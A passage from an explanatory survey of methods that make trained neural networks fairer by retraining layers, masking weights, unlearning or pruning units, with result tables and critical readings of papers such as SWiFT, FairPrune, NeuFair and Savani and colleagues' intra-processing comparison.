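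Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that such a network has usually learned the relevant features well but combines them badly. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, the representation, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of those numbers. If the representation already describes the hair, retraining the last layer on a small dataset with equally many examples from each group should be enough.

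Mao and colleagues tested this argument by cutting the hair out of 29,300 CelebA images and placing it on a grey background. They kept the earlier layers fixed, retrained the last layer on 428 of these pictures, and tested it on the rest. Accuracy in the worst group was 86 percent, slightly higher than for a network originally trained on balanced data, so the representation did contain the information about hair. However, the test is easier than the real task because the pictures contain no face to mislead the last layer.

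The full method freezes the representation, replaces the last layer, and trains the new layer on balanced data with a penalty for unequal error rates. The table gives the equalized odds gap, which is the larger of the gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate, averaged over 20 runs.

| Training | Accuracy on new images | Gap on the data used for training | Gap on new images |
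|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with penalty | 0.914 | 0.000 | 0.499 |
| Last layer, validation data | 0.913 | 0.308 | 0.327 |
| Last layer, balanced data | 0.908 | 0.100 | 0.207 |
| Last layer, validation data, with penalty | 0.901 | 0.177 | 0.153 |
| Last layer, balanced data, with penalty | 0.892 | 0.031 | 0.107 |

The first row shows overfitting. The whole network satisfied the penalty perfectly by memorising the training images, but it had the largest gap of the five methods on new images. The last layer of a ResNet-18 has only about 1,000 weights, so it can't memorise nearly as much.

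A hospital or bank should probably expect the fourth row's result of 0.153, not the last row's 0.107. The last row uses balanced data containing all 1,569 blond men from the training and validation data, while an organisation with only its own validation data would have had 182. A better penalty might also improve the fourth row's result. As printed, the penalty divides each group's errors by the size of the whole group, when it should divide them by the number of people with the relevant label. On balanced data, this changes the penalty only by a constant factor. On the validation data, blond men are only 2 percent of the men, so mistakes about them barely affect the penalty.

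It is also not clear that the last layer is special. When Mao and colleagues retrained other blocks of the network on the balanced data with the penalty, every block except the input layer avoided the overfitting, and one of the early blocks typically did best. Starting from a trained network and balancing the data may matter more than which layer changes. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined Kirichenko and colleagues' method on medical data and found that it can raise accuracy in the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

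*Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (Du et al., 2021) also keeps the representation fixed. It pairs people who have the same label but belong to different groups, averages their two representations, and trains the final layers on the averages. Suppose the first number in a representation describes hair and the second describes the face. A blond woman might have (0.9, 0.8) and a blond man (0.9, 0.2), which average to (0.9, 0.5). A dark-haired woman and man with (0.1, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.2) average to (0.1, 0.5). The second number is 0.5 in both averages, so it can't help predict the label, and training puts the weight on the first.

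Real representations rarely separate features so neatly. If one number mixes information about hair and face, averaging can't remove one without blurring the other, and no choice of last layer can fully separate them. The earlier layers then have to change as well.

### Changing each weight by a different amount

An engineer can also let every weight change but limit how much, which is a compromise between retraining the whole network and retraining one layer. *SWiFT* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this by giving each weight a number between 0 and 1, called a soft mask. A weight with a mask of 0.1 takes only 10 percent of each step that gradient descent would normally make.

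The mask depends on how much each weight matters for bias and for prediction. To measure importance for prediction, the method calculates the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the weight, squares it, and averages over the data. A large value means that a small change to the weight would affect the predictions a lot. It does the same with a smooth proxy for equalized odds to measure importance for bias. After rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 within each layer, the mask is

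M = tanh(importance for bias / importance for prediction)

where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. If the two values are 0.2 and 0.8, M = tanh(0.25) ≈ 0.24, so the weight changes slowly. If they are 0.8 and 0.2, M = tanh(4) ≈ 1, and it changes at full speed. A weight that matters equally for both gets tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, so the mask protects only weights that matter clearly more for prediction.

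Fine-tuning then has two steps:

1. Freeze the last layer and adjust the earlier ones, with every gradient multiplied by its mask. The loss at this stage is mostly the bias proxy.
2. In the last layer, set every weight with an above-average mask to zero. Then freeze the earlier layers and retrain the last one, with a loss that is mostly about prediction.

The first step is meant to remove bias from the representation, and the second to recombine the cleaned-up features. *BMFT* (2024), an earlier method from the same group, used a hard mask, which freezes some weights completely and lets the others change freely. It also reset the entire last layer.

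Yan and colleagues do this fine-tuning on a small dataset that they call external. It comes from the same collection as the training data, but the network didn't train on it. To build it, they keep everyone in the smaller group and sample an equal number from the other, with the same mix of labels. For skin images, this left about 3,600 images for skin tone and 11,000 for sex, compared with 45,489 for the original training. Each of the two steps took a tenth as many passes through the data as the original training.

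The method was tested on images from other sources, a harder and more realistic test than most studies in this field use. The skin networks distinguish melanoma from other lesions, and the chest networks detect a collapsed lung. AUC is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The results are averages over five versions of the ResNet-50 network, before and after the correction.

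| Test images and attribute | AUC | Statistical parity difference | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin (Fitzpatrick-17k), skin tone | 0.586 → 0.668 | 0.144 → 0.092 | 0.159 → 0.096 |
| Skin (DDI), skin tone | 0.601 → 0.625 | 0.101 → 0.063 | 0.113 → 0.064 |
| Skin (Atlas), sex | 0.788 → 0.789 | 0.026 → 0.012 | 0.031 → 0.010 |
| Skin (PAD-UFES-20), sex | 0.717 → 0.728 | 0.009 → 0.006 | 0.036 → 0.031 |
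| Chest (CheXpert), age | 0.871 → 0.873 | 0.109 → 0.059 | 0.051 → 0.025 |
| Chest (CheXpert), sex | 0.871 → 0.880 | 0.013 → 0.010 | 0.013 → 0.007 |
| Chest (NIH), age | 0.785 → 0.792 | 0.063 → 0.049 | 0.078 → 0.062 |
| Chest (NIH), sex | 0.785 → 0.791 | 0.031 → 0.040 | 0.041 → 0.035 |

The AUC never fell, and every other figure improved except the statistical parity difference between the sexes on the NIH X-rays, which grew. The largest gains were for skin tone on Fitzpatrick-17k, where the original network was barely better than guessing. Its AUC after retuning was 0.668, still far too low for diagnosing melanoma. The results also depend on the network. With DenseNet-121, the age gap on CheXpert fell only from 0.120 to 0.111, and the AUC dropped by 0.001.

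Additional training data can't explain the improvement on Fitzpatrick-17k. Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole network on the same balanced images without a fairness term, and its AUC and both gaps barely changed. In their tests, bias gradient descent/ascent left the statistical parity difference at 0.144. Developers usually tune their own method more carefully than others, so this comparison may favor Yan and colleagues' method.

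A more useful test replaced the mask with random numbers. On Fitzpatrick-17k, the random mask reduced the equalized odds gap from 0.159 to 0.128, about half the improvement from the real soft mask. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the two-step procedure, regardless of which weights it favours. A hard mask reduced the gap to 0.102, but results varied too much between runs to distinguish this from the soft mask's 0.096. The soft mask had a clearer advantage in AUC, at 0.668 compared with 0.622 for the hard mask.

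The two steps also depend heavily on each other. The first alone reduced the gap to 0.125, and the second alone to 0.146. Yan and colleagues say that each step alone still beat the original network, but the second left the AUC unchanged and made the statistical parity difference very slightly worse. That result is further evidence against retraining only the last layer, at least when the representation is poor. *BMFT* reports an AUC of only 0.589 on the Atlas images for Mao and colleagues' last-layer method. In the later experiments, the same method reached 0.774 on those images, close to the original network's 0.788, so its performance seems to vary greatly with the setup.

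The masks suggest that the right layers to change vary from case to case, so an engineer who chooses a layer to retrain in advance may well choose the wrong one. For skin tone, the highest mask values were in the early and middle layers, which respond to simple properties such as colour. For age on chest X-rays, they were in the deeper layers.

Most of these experiments compare two groups. When an attribute has more than two, Yan and colleagues find the groups with the highest and lowest AUC and treat them as the only two. With six skin tones, this reduced the difference in AUC between the best and worst groups from 0.048 to 0.030. With five age groups, the difference fell only from 0.072 to 0.068.

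### Unlearning and weight differences

The use of squared gradients to measure a weight's importance comes partly from machine unlearning, which removes the effect of chosen training examples from a model without retraining it. Chen, Yang and others applied unlearning to bias in *Fast model debias with machine unlearning*, a paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. Their method relies on influence functions, which estimate how the parameters would differ if a certain example had been missing from the training data:

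change in θ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

Here n is the number of training examples, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on that example, and H measures how sharply the total loss curves around the trained parameters.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, the average of 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is 4. With a loss of ½(θ − z)² for each value z, H is 1 and the gradient for the value 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the parameter by −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5. The true average without the 10 is 2, so the predicted change is in the right direction but too small. The prediction is more accurate when each example is a smaller part of the data.

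To reduce bias, an engineer can estimate how training examples contribute to the gap between groups and then change the weights to cancel that contribution. Chen and others use a small set of counterfactual examples for the correction, so they don't need all the original training data. The method uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. For a network with 11 million weights, this matrix has over 100 trillion entries, so engineers have to approximate it or restrict the correction to a few layers.

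Correcting the network with weight differences doesn't require H. The engineer fine-tunes a copy of the network on data that exaggerate the bias, measures how far each weight moved, and moves the original weight a fraction of that distance in the opposite direction. If a weight rises from 0.50 to 0.58 in the copy, a fraction of one half lowers the original to 0.46. The difference also includes anything else the copy learned from those data, so the engineer has to try several fractions and check the accuracy and the gap for each.

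## Can removing parts of a neural network make it fairer?

Pruning permanently removes units or connections from a trained neural network. Engineers usually do it to save memory and computing time, often with little loss of accuracy. Pruning might also make the network fairer, if some units contribute a lot to the gap between groups but little to accuracy. In a lender's network, for example, one unit might respond mainly to zip codes and another to repayment history. Removing the zip code unit could narrow the gap with almost no loss of accuracy, but removing the repayment unit would make the predictions much less accurate.

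The direct way to test whether a unit contributes to the gap between two groups is to remove it and check whether the gap shrinks while performance holds up, using people whose records played no part in choosing the unit. A difference in how the unit responds to the two groups isn't enough evidence, because later layers may make little use of its output or cancel it out. Removing the chosen units should also work better than removing the same number at random or changing the decision threshold. The threshold comparison matters because removing units may just reduce the number of people approved, which can narrow the gap by itself.

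### Removing units by their influence on the gap

Marcinkevičs and colleagues rank units using the differentiable proxies described in the previous section, which put average scores in place of approval rates. The influence of unit j in layer l is

S = (1/N) Σᵢ ∂μ̃/∂z(xᵢ)

where μ̃ is the proxy, N is the number of people in the validation data, and z(xᵢ) is the sum that the unit receives from the layer before when the network processes person i. Each derivative measures how much the proxy would change if that sum rose slightly.

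For statistical parity, the formula has a simple meaning. Apart from a constant factor, a unit's influence is its average effect on scores in group 0 minus its average effect on scores in group 1. Most networks use units that output zero when their input is negative, so a unit has an effect only on the people for whom it is "on". Suppose that three units each raise the score by 0.2 per point of input when they are on:

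| Unit | On in group 0 | On in group 1 | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 4 people | 3 of 4 people | 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10 |
| B | 2 of 4 people | 2 of 4 people | 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 |
| C | 3 of 4 people | 1 of 4 people | 0.15 − 0.05 = +0.10 |

If group 0 has the lower approval rate, the gap is negative and unit A contributes to it. Unit C works against the gap, so removing it would make matters worse. The procedure is as follows:

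1. Measure the network's bias on the validation data and calculate the influence of every unit.
2. Remove the units that push hardest in the direction of the bias. With 50 rounds, each round removes about 2 percent of the units. In a fully connected layer, removing a unit means setting all its outgoing weights to zero.
3. Find the threshold with the best balanced accuracy, then record the balanced accuracy and the actual bias.
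4. Recalculate the influence of the remaining units, since each removal changes what the others do, and return to step 2.
5. After the last round, return the version with the least bias among those above a set performance floor.

The influence score depends on whether a unit is on, but not on how strongly. Suppose a unit is on for everyone, with an average output of 1 in group 0 and 3 in group 1, and each point of output adds 0.1 to the network's score. The unit accounts for 0.2 of the gap in average scores, but its influence is zero because its effect per point is the same in both groups. Multiplying each derivative by the unit's output would correct this with almost no extra computation. The flaw can cause the procedure to overlook useful removals, but it can't make a biased network appear fair, because step 3 measures the real bias.

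In most of the tests by Marcinkevičs and colleagues, pruning did slightly worse than bias gradient descent/ascent and varied more from run to run. They suggest that pruning can reach only a limited number of different networks, especially when the original is small. Pruning can only remove parts of the network, whereas gradient descent can change every weight by any amount.

### Weights that matter to one group more than the other

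Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *FairPrune*, remove single weights instead of whole units, and they look at each group's accuracy instead of its approval rate. They start from an estimate, first used in 1989 to shrink networks, of how much the error will rise if a weight θ is set to zero:

½hθ²

Here h is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight, which measures how sharply the error curves upwards as the weight moves away from its trained value. FairPrune calculates h separately for the worse-served group (h₀) and the better-served group (h₁), and gives each weight the score

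s = ½θ²(h₀ − βh₁)

The method then removes the weights with the lowest scores. The number β controls how much accuracy it will sacrifice in the better-served group.

Suppose that removing a certain weight would raise the error by 0.05 in the worse-served group and by 0.50 in the other. With β = 0.33, its score is 0.05 − 0.33 × 0.50 = −0.115. A weight whose removal changes neither group's error has a score of 0, so FairPrune removes the useful weight first. By design, the method makes predictions worse for the better-served group, as well as removing parts that cause unfairness.

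Wu and colleagues average the scores over many small batches, remove 5 or 10 percent of the weights, and repeat until the network meets a fairness target. They don't retrain the network afterwards. They tested this on two skin-image collections, Fitzpatrick-17k, with 114 conditions, and ISIC 2019, with nine diagnostic categories. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) with the true positive rate. "Ordinary pruning" removes the same share of weights, 35 percent on Fitzpatrick-17k and 50 percent on ISIC, but chooses them using the 1989 estimate without regard to groups.

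| Patients | Original | Ordinary pruning | FairPrune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick-17k, dark skin | 0.546 | 0.536 | 0.507 |
| Fitzpatrick-17k, light skin | 0.473 | 0.475 | 0.459 |
| ISIC 2019, female | 0.744 | 0.749 | 0.707 |
| ISIC 2019, male | 0.716 | 0.711 | 0.710 |

FairPrune narrowed the gap from 0.073 to 0.048 on the first dataset and from 0.028 to 0.003 on the second. But the F1 score fell for both groups on both datasets, so even the patients it was meant to help got slightly worse diagnoses. On Fitzpatrick-17k, ordinary pruning produced almost half of this reduction in the gap and left light-skinned patients with better diagnoses than FairPrune did.

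The alternatives tested in the paper were no better than FairPrune. On ISIC, two adversarial training methods lowered the average F1 score to 0.675 and 0.660, compared with 0.709 for FairPrune, and left wider gaps between groups. A later method, *Achieving Fairness Through Channel Pruning for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis* (2024), removes whole channels, the separate maps of features that an image network computes in each layer. On Fitzpatrick-17k, it improved the trade-off between accuracy and fairness for every method it was combined with.

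### Searching for combinations of units

Both approaches score units or weights one at a time, although the effect of removing one depends on which others are missing. In *NeuFAIR*, Dasu, Kumar and colleagues (2024) instead search for a good combination to remove. They give each unit in the hidden layers (the layers between input and output) an on/off setting. A network with 48 hidden units has 2⁴⁸ possible combinations of settings, about 280 trillion, which is too many to try.

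Their tool, NeuFair, gives each setting a cost, and lower is better:

cost = U + p × U_original if the F1 score is below the floor, and cost = U otherwise

U is the equalized odds gap (the larger of the two error-rate gaps). In the experiments, the penalty p is 3 and the floor is 98 percent of the original network's F1 score.

Suppose the original network has a gap of 0.10, so its cost is 0.10. A candidate with some units switched off has a gap of only 0.04, but its F1 score is below the floor. Its cost is therefore 0.04 + 3 × 0.10 = 0.34, which is worse than the original's. A candidate with a gap of 0.07 and an acceptable F1 score has a cost of 0.07, the lowest of the three. Even a candidate with no gap would have a cost of 0.30 if its F1 score were too low. This rules out the useless classifier that rejects everybody, which is the fallback solution under Savani and colleagues' objective.

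NeuFair searches by simulated annealing, a method named after the slow cooling of metal:

1. Start from a random setting with a few units off, and calculate its cost on the validation data.
2. Pick one unit at random and switch it on or off.
3. If the cost falls or stays the same, keep the change. If the cost rises by Δ, keep the change anyway with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is the "temperature".
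4. Lower the temperature slightly and return to step 2. When time runs out, return the best setting found.

Accepting an occasional bad move lets the search leave a setting that no single switch can improve. If a switch worsens the objective by 0.02, the search accepts it 67 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.05 and 14 percent of the time at 0.01. As the temperature falls, the search therefore shifts from exploring widely to improving what it has found.

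Dasu and colleagues gave each search one hour on a desktop computer. They trained ten networks for each of seven benchmarks, including one on credit card defaults and one (MEPS16) on the use of medical services. The gaps below are averages in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Original gap, new people | Gap after, validation data | Gap after, new people | F1 score, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
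| Adult, sex | 11.6 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 0.667 → 0.652 |
| Adult, race | 8.3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 0.667 → 0.656 |
| COMPAS, sex | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.967 → 0.954 |
| COMPAS, race | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.967 → 0.954 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 14.7 | 0.9 | 7.3 | 0.553 → 0.537 |
| Credit default, sex | 9.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 0.530 → 0.519 |
| MEPS16, race | 20.6 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 0.533 → 0.507 |

The gap fell on six of the seven benchmarks, by up to 69 percent on credit default. But it was always larger on new people than on the validation data. On Bank Marketing, the search seemed to nearly close the gap, but half of it remained for new customers. A search that tries thousands of combinations will find some that look fair by luck.

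The method failed only on COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute. The gap narrowed in four of the ten networks, stayed the same in one and widened in five, in one case from 0.8 to 5.5 points. Dasu and colleagues attribute this to slight overfitting and to an original gap so small that there was little to correct. The networks were also unusually accurate, at about 97 percent, compared with 65 to 69 percent in other studies of COMPAS, so this version of the data probably contains a feature that nearly reveals the outcome being predicted.

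In one of the 70 runs, on credit default, the search found no setting above the F1 floor. When Dasu and colleagues lowered the floor to 96 percent, the search found a setting that cut that network's gap from 13.2 to 6.3 points.

To check how close the search comes to the best answer, they also trained five small networks with 32 hidden units and tried every way of switching off between four and nine of those units. Testing these roughly 43 million settings took 60 hours. In an hour, simulated annealing found the best setting for two of the networks and came within 0.08 points of it for the other three. Over 90 percent of the settings fell below the F1 floor, so switching off units at random would nearly always do too much damage.

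Pruning can also have a limited effect. In the same test, even the best of the 43 million settings reduced the gap for one of the five networks only from 17.9 to 13.7 points. Removing a single unit usually helps even less. On MEPS16, switching off the unit with the largest effect on fairness lowered the gap from 20.6 to 19.2 points, while the full search lowered it to 8.4. On credit default, however, removing one unit achieved half of the full search's improvement.

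Some of NeuFair's success may come from predicting fewer positives. Accuracy rose on Bank Marketing, credit default and MEPS16, which Dasu and colleagues attribute to more negative predictions on datasets where 78 to 88 percent of people have negative labels. Fewer positive predictions can also shrink both gaps in equalized odds. One could test this by raising the original network's threshold until it makes equally few positive predictions, then comparing the gaps.

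### Turning down individual features

In *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions*, Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) apply the same remove-and-measure test to the input features. Their network gives each feature an attention weight. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much each feature contributes to the combined description that the later layers use.

One method works on a trained network by setting the attention weight of one feature at a time to zero for everyone and recording how fairness and accuracy change. If the statistical parity difference shrinks or stays the same, the method counts that feature as unfair. It then multiplies the attention weights of the unfair features by a number between 0 and 1, where 0 removes them. An engineer can try several values without retraining.

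In an artificial dataset, a second feature usually matches the protected attribute and also helps predict the label. Removing the protected attribute made little difference to fairness or accuracy, while removing the second feature greatly reduced both the gap and the accuracy. The test correctly identifies the second feature as the source of the gap, but no setting of the attention weights can separate the useful part of that feature from the unfair part.

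In another experiment, a network read short biographies and decided whether each person was a nurse or a dentist. The true positive rate for nurses differed by 0.19 between women and men. Removing the network's attention to gendered words reduced the difference to 0.03 and lowered accuracy from 0.958 to 0.951. Deleting the same words before training was less effective, leaving a difference of 0.06 and an accuracy of 0.946. The words came from a list supplied with the dataset, so the experiment tested removing known features but not finding unknown ones.

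Mehrabi and colleagues call their method post-processing. By the definitions used here, it is closer to intra-processing, because it changes how the trained network calculates its scores and doesn't need to know anyone's group when making decisions. It works only on networks that use attention over their input features, and most classifiers for tabular data don't.

### When pruning for size harms some groups more

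Companies prune far more often to save memory than to improve fairness. In *Prune Responsibly*, Paganini (2020) trained and repeatedly pruned image networks, producing 120,906 models, and found that pruning reduced accuracy most for classes that had few training examples or were visually complex. These classes were categories such as digits and objects, not groups of people, but one case study also compared accuracy across people. Heavy pruning reduced a network's accuracy at recognising handwritten digits from 97 to 78 percent. The average drop was about the same for three groups of writers, but for one writer accuracy fell from 100 to 48 percent.

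Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, found that removing weights hurt accuracy more for some demographic groups than for others. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify faces by ethnicity and removed the weights closest to zero. Accuracy held steady or rose for White people, who made up 42 percent of the data. It fell drastically for the smallest category, "Others", which made up 7 percent.

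They explain this with a limit on how much the loss of a group a can increase:

increase ≤ ‖gₐ‖d + ½λₐd²

plus terms that are negligible when d is small. Here d is the distance that pruning moves the weights, ‖gₐ‖ is the size of the gradient of the group's loss, and λₐ is the sharpest upward curve of that loss. The distance is the same for everyone, but the other two quantities can differ a lot.

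The gradients differ because training minimizes the groups' combined loss. At the end of training, the gradient for the whole dataset is close to zero, but the gradient for each group needn't be. If group 1 makes up 80 percent of the data and group 0 makes up 20 percent, their gradients cancel only if group 0's is four times as large. Changing the weights could still lower the small group's loss, but it would raise the large group's loss enough that the overall loss wouldn't fall.

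The curvature is greater for groups with many people near the decision boundary, because it depends partly on f(1 − f), where f is a person's score. This product is 0.25 for a score of 0.5 but only 0.09 for a score of 0.9. A small change to the weights can easily reverse a prediction near the boundary.

Suppose d = 0.5. If group 1 has a gradient of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.4, its loss can rise by at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. If both quantities are four times as large in group 0, its limit is 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. In the experiments, the groups with large gradients and curvatures generally did lose more accuracy, although a higher limit doesn't prove that a group will be harmed more.

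This analysis also shows a weakness in FairPrune. Its formula leaves out the gradient because the network has finished training, which is reasonable for the whole dataset but not for each group separately. Its estimates of how much a weight matters to each group are therefore least reliable for small groups.

As a remedy, Tran and colleagues retrain the network with a constraint that keeps every group's average loss equal. They tested this on a small network that classified ethnicity, with age as the protected attribute. After they removed 90 percent of the weights, the retraining reduced the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served age groups from 0.134 to 0.050, but it also lowered overall accuracy from 0.559 to 0.472. With 70 percent removed, the same retraining widened the gap slightly.

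### How both findings can hold

Removing weights can make a network more or less fair because a weight can matter much more to one group than to another. FairPrune uses group labels to find such weights and removes those that matter mainly to the group for which the network already works better. Compression removes small weights without checking which groups they matter to. A pattern that helps only a few people in the training data may well depend on small weights, because few examples made them larger during training.

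The two lines of research also measure fairness differently. Dai, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Fairness and Model Pruning Through Bi-level Optimization*, distinguish the accuracy gap after pruning from the difference in how much accuracy each group loses. Suppose a network classifies 90 percent of group 1 and 80 percent of group 0 correctly. If pruning lowers accuracy on group 1 to 80 percent and leaves group 0 unchanged, the gap closes, but group 1 bears all the harm. If accuracy falls by five points for both groups, they are harmed equally, but the gap remains. FairPrune is designed to produce the first outcome, which Tran and colleagues would count as unfair because their theory defines fairness as an equal increase in loss across groups.

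Compression doesn't always widen the gap between groups. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary pruning narrowed it on Fitzpatrick-17k and widened it on ISIC. In Tran and colleagues' test with age groups, the gap without any correction was 0.179 with 30 percent of the weights removed and 0.134 with 90 percent removed.

Meyer and Wong (2022), in *A Fair Loss Function for Network Pruning*, also got mixed results. When they pruned networks that recognise blond hair in CelebA, performance for men usually fell faster than for everyone else. Training on a sample with equal numbers of blond and non-blond men and women reduced this difference but didn't remove it. On Fitzpatrick-17k, they trained only on light skin, so the networks were much worse on dark skin than on medium skin even before pruning. Pruning didn't widen that gap, and performance fell slightly more on medium skin.

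Meyer and Wong's correction needs no group labels. During pruning and retraining, it gives more weight to people whom the original network classified with little confidence. It also trains the smaller network to copy the original's predictions, except where the original was wrong. This largely prevented the additional harm to men on CelebA with a ResNet-18, but it helped little or not at all on Fitzpatrick-17k. The correction can limit the bias that pruning introduces, but it doesn't remove bias the original network already had.

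### Pruning and retraining together

To get a network that is both small and fair, an engineer could make it fair and then prune it, or prune it and then retrain it with a fairness constraint. Dai and colleagues found that neither order works consistently. Pruning a fair network can make it unfair again, and retraining a pruned one can reduce accuracy, because pruning may already have removed the useful connections.

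Their method, bi-level fair pruning, makes both choices together. A mask m has one entry per weight, 1 to keep it and 0 to remove it, and θ stands for the weights. The problem has two levels:

- Outer level: choose the mask m that gives the lowest prediction loss once the weights have adapted to it, while keeping no more than k weights.
- Inner level: for a given mask, find the weights θ with the lowest prediction loss, while keeping the accuracy gap between groups within a tolerance.

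Solving the inner problem completely for every possible mask would take far too long. The method instead lets each mask entry take any value between 0 and 1, replaces the accuracy gap with a smooth proxy, and alternates small gradient steps on the weights and the mask. Both kinds of step use the proxy, so fairness affects which connections the method keeps and what weights they have.

Dai and colleagues trained networks on the training data from CelebA and LFW, two collections of face photographs, then pruned and fine-tuned them on the validation data, as in intra-processing. With 80 percent of the weights removed, the method was 6 percent more accurate at recognising blond hair in CelebA than the other pruning methods, and it had a smaller gap between men and women. It needed about 94 percent fewer training steps than pruning first and correcting afterwards. But each step may take longer,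 and Dai and colleagues didn't compare running times.

They also tried leaving fairness out of either the mask steps or the weight steps. The gap widened in both cases. Accuracy fell only when fairness was left out of the mask steps, while leaving it out of the weight steps widened the gap most in heavily pruned networks. Meyer and Wong likewise found that their correction worked better when they applied it to both pruning and retraining. So choosing the right parts to remove helps, but the remaining weights also need to be adjusted, which FairPrune and NeuFair don't do. The evidence for the bi-level method comes from small networks, two face datasets and a single protected attribute with two groups.

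### Pruning language models

Researchers have also applied these ideas to models that generate text, where bias usually means that the model writes different things about different groups. By 2022, Xu and Hu had proposed reducing bias in language models by combining pruning with knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to copy a larger one, according to Meyer and Wong. *Less Is More?* (2025) prunes models that summarise opinions by removing weights that process little of the input but strongly affect the output. In preliminary tests, a version that favoured the weights with the largest gradients sometimes made the model collapse.

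*Fairness Pruning* (2026) compares a model's internal activity on pairs of prompts that differ in one demographic detail. It gives each unit one score for how differently it responds to the two prompts and another for its importance to the model, then switches off the chosen units to see whether they cause the bias. This test is essential because a unit may respond to the demographic detail without affecting what the model writes.

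Another method, Attention Pruning, uses a form of simulated annealing to choose which attention heads to remove. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that relate words to each other. *FORGE* (2026) compares it on the small model GPT-2 with a method that edits weights. Editing reduced the measured bias by 94.1 percent and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 3.1 percent. Pruning reduced the bias by 73.9 percent and raised perplexity by 19.2 percent. The developers of the editing method made this comparison, but their explanation is plausible: an attention head does many jobs, and removing it ends all of them.

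## How well does it work, and when does it fail?

Two teams have compared several intra-processing methods directly with output correction: Savani and colleagues in 2020, when they introduced intra-processing, and Marcinkevičs and colleagues in 2022. Each team was testing its own methods. The 2022 study is more useful because it gives figures for every method and includes cases where intra-processing failed.

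### The first comparison

Savani and colleagues compared their three algorithms and the converted adversarial method with the three post-processing methods described earlier. They used the Adult, COMPAS, Bank Marketing and CelebA datasets. For each test on tabular data, they trained five networks from different random starting points. They scored the methods by φ, which equals the balanced accuracy if the bias is below 0.05 and is 0 otherwise.

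They conclude that intra-processing significantly outperformed post-processing, sometimes even on the measure that a post-processing method targets. They caution that intra-processing is inherently more powerful because it can change the weights and, more seriously, that only the intra-processing methods had access to φ. Suppose a post-processing method reduces the gap to 0.06 with a balanced accuracy of 0.80, while a method tuned to the limit stops at 0.049 with a balanced accuracy of 0.70. The first method scores 0 because its gap is over the limit, and the second scores 0.70, even though the gaps are almost the same and the first method is much more accurate.

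Savani and colleagues respond that intra-processing sometimes achieved both a higher φ and a lower bias than post-processing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a post-processing method that misses the bias limit gets a φ of 0. Any method that meets the limit then beats it on both measures, even one that rejects everybody.

The choice of tests may also have favoured intra-processing. The main charts in the conference version cover six combinations of dataset, protected attribute and measure. Four of them use statistical parity difference, which only one of the three post-processing methods (reject option classification) aims to reduce. The charts also leave out cases where the original network already met the limit, so they can't show whether a method harms a network that was already fair enough. They give the median φ of five networks, so a method could miss the limit on two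 of them and still appear successful.

Two of the conference's four reviewers also saw little advantage in the more elaborate algorithms over random perturbation. Reviewers asked for a comparison with Multiaccuracy Boost, an earlier method that corrects a trained model using validation data, and one lowered their score over it. The published experiments don't include that comparison. The meta-review had also asked for a standard presentation that would make comparison easier, but Savani and colleagues published most of their results only as charts.

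### The face photographs

The results on CelebA are harder to interpret. *Debiasing Facial Prediction Models with Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2020), a post by Abacus.AI, the company behind the research, reports that adversarial fine-tuning improved both accuracy and average odds difference compared with the original network and with random perturbation. In the longer version of the research paper, the task is to recognise whether a person is young. The original network has a balanced accuracy of 0.82 to 0.83 in three runs, adversarial fine-tuning has 0.91 to 0.92, and equalized odds post-processing has 0.98. Savani and colleagues crossed out the scores of runs that missed the bias limit, so the method with the highest score isn't necessarily the best.

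The 0.98 is almost certainly a mistake. The form of equalized odds post-processing that adjusts yes-or-no decisions can only keep or randomly reverse them within each group, which adds no information about anyone's age. If the corrected decisions were 98 percent accurate in both groups, the original decisions must have been at least that accurate in both, and the original network could not have scored 0.82 overall.

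The gain from adversarial fine-tuning may have little to do with the bias term in its loss function. Savani and colleagues had used 40,000 images to train only the last layers of the original network for this task. As they describe it, adversarial fine-tuning adjusts every weight and uses more labelled images. Fine-tuning the network for equally long without the bias term would be a good check.

The two versions of the paper also conflict. The conference version lists the same three scores for adversarial fine-tuning (0.914, 0.917 and 0.905) under a different task, recognising smiles. In that table, the original network scores between 0.52 and 0.54, barely better than guessing. At least one of the tables must contain the wrong figures or describe the wrong task, so neither is a sound basis for ranking the methods.

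### Three outcomes in one study

Marcinkevičs and colleagues repeated each experiment on 20 random splits of the data into training, validation and test sets. They compared their two methods, bias gradient descent/ascent and pruning, with two of Savani and colleagues' algorithms and two post-processing methods. In an appendix, they also trained networks from scratch with Zhang and colleagues' adversarial in-processing method.

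Three of their tests had very different outcomes. Each cell gives the remaining gap, then the balanced accuracy, both measured on new people. The gap is the statistical parity difference in the first two tests and the equal opportunity difference in the third, which used a VGG-16 network.

| Method | MIMIC-III, insurance type | Adult, sex | Pneumonia X-rays, ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | −0.19, 0.75 | −0.32, 0.82 | −0.14, 0.73 |
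| Bias gradient descent/ascent | −0.01, 0.73 | −0.01, 0.66 | −0.08, 0.71 |
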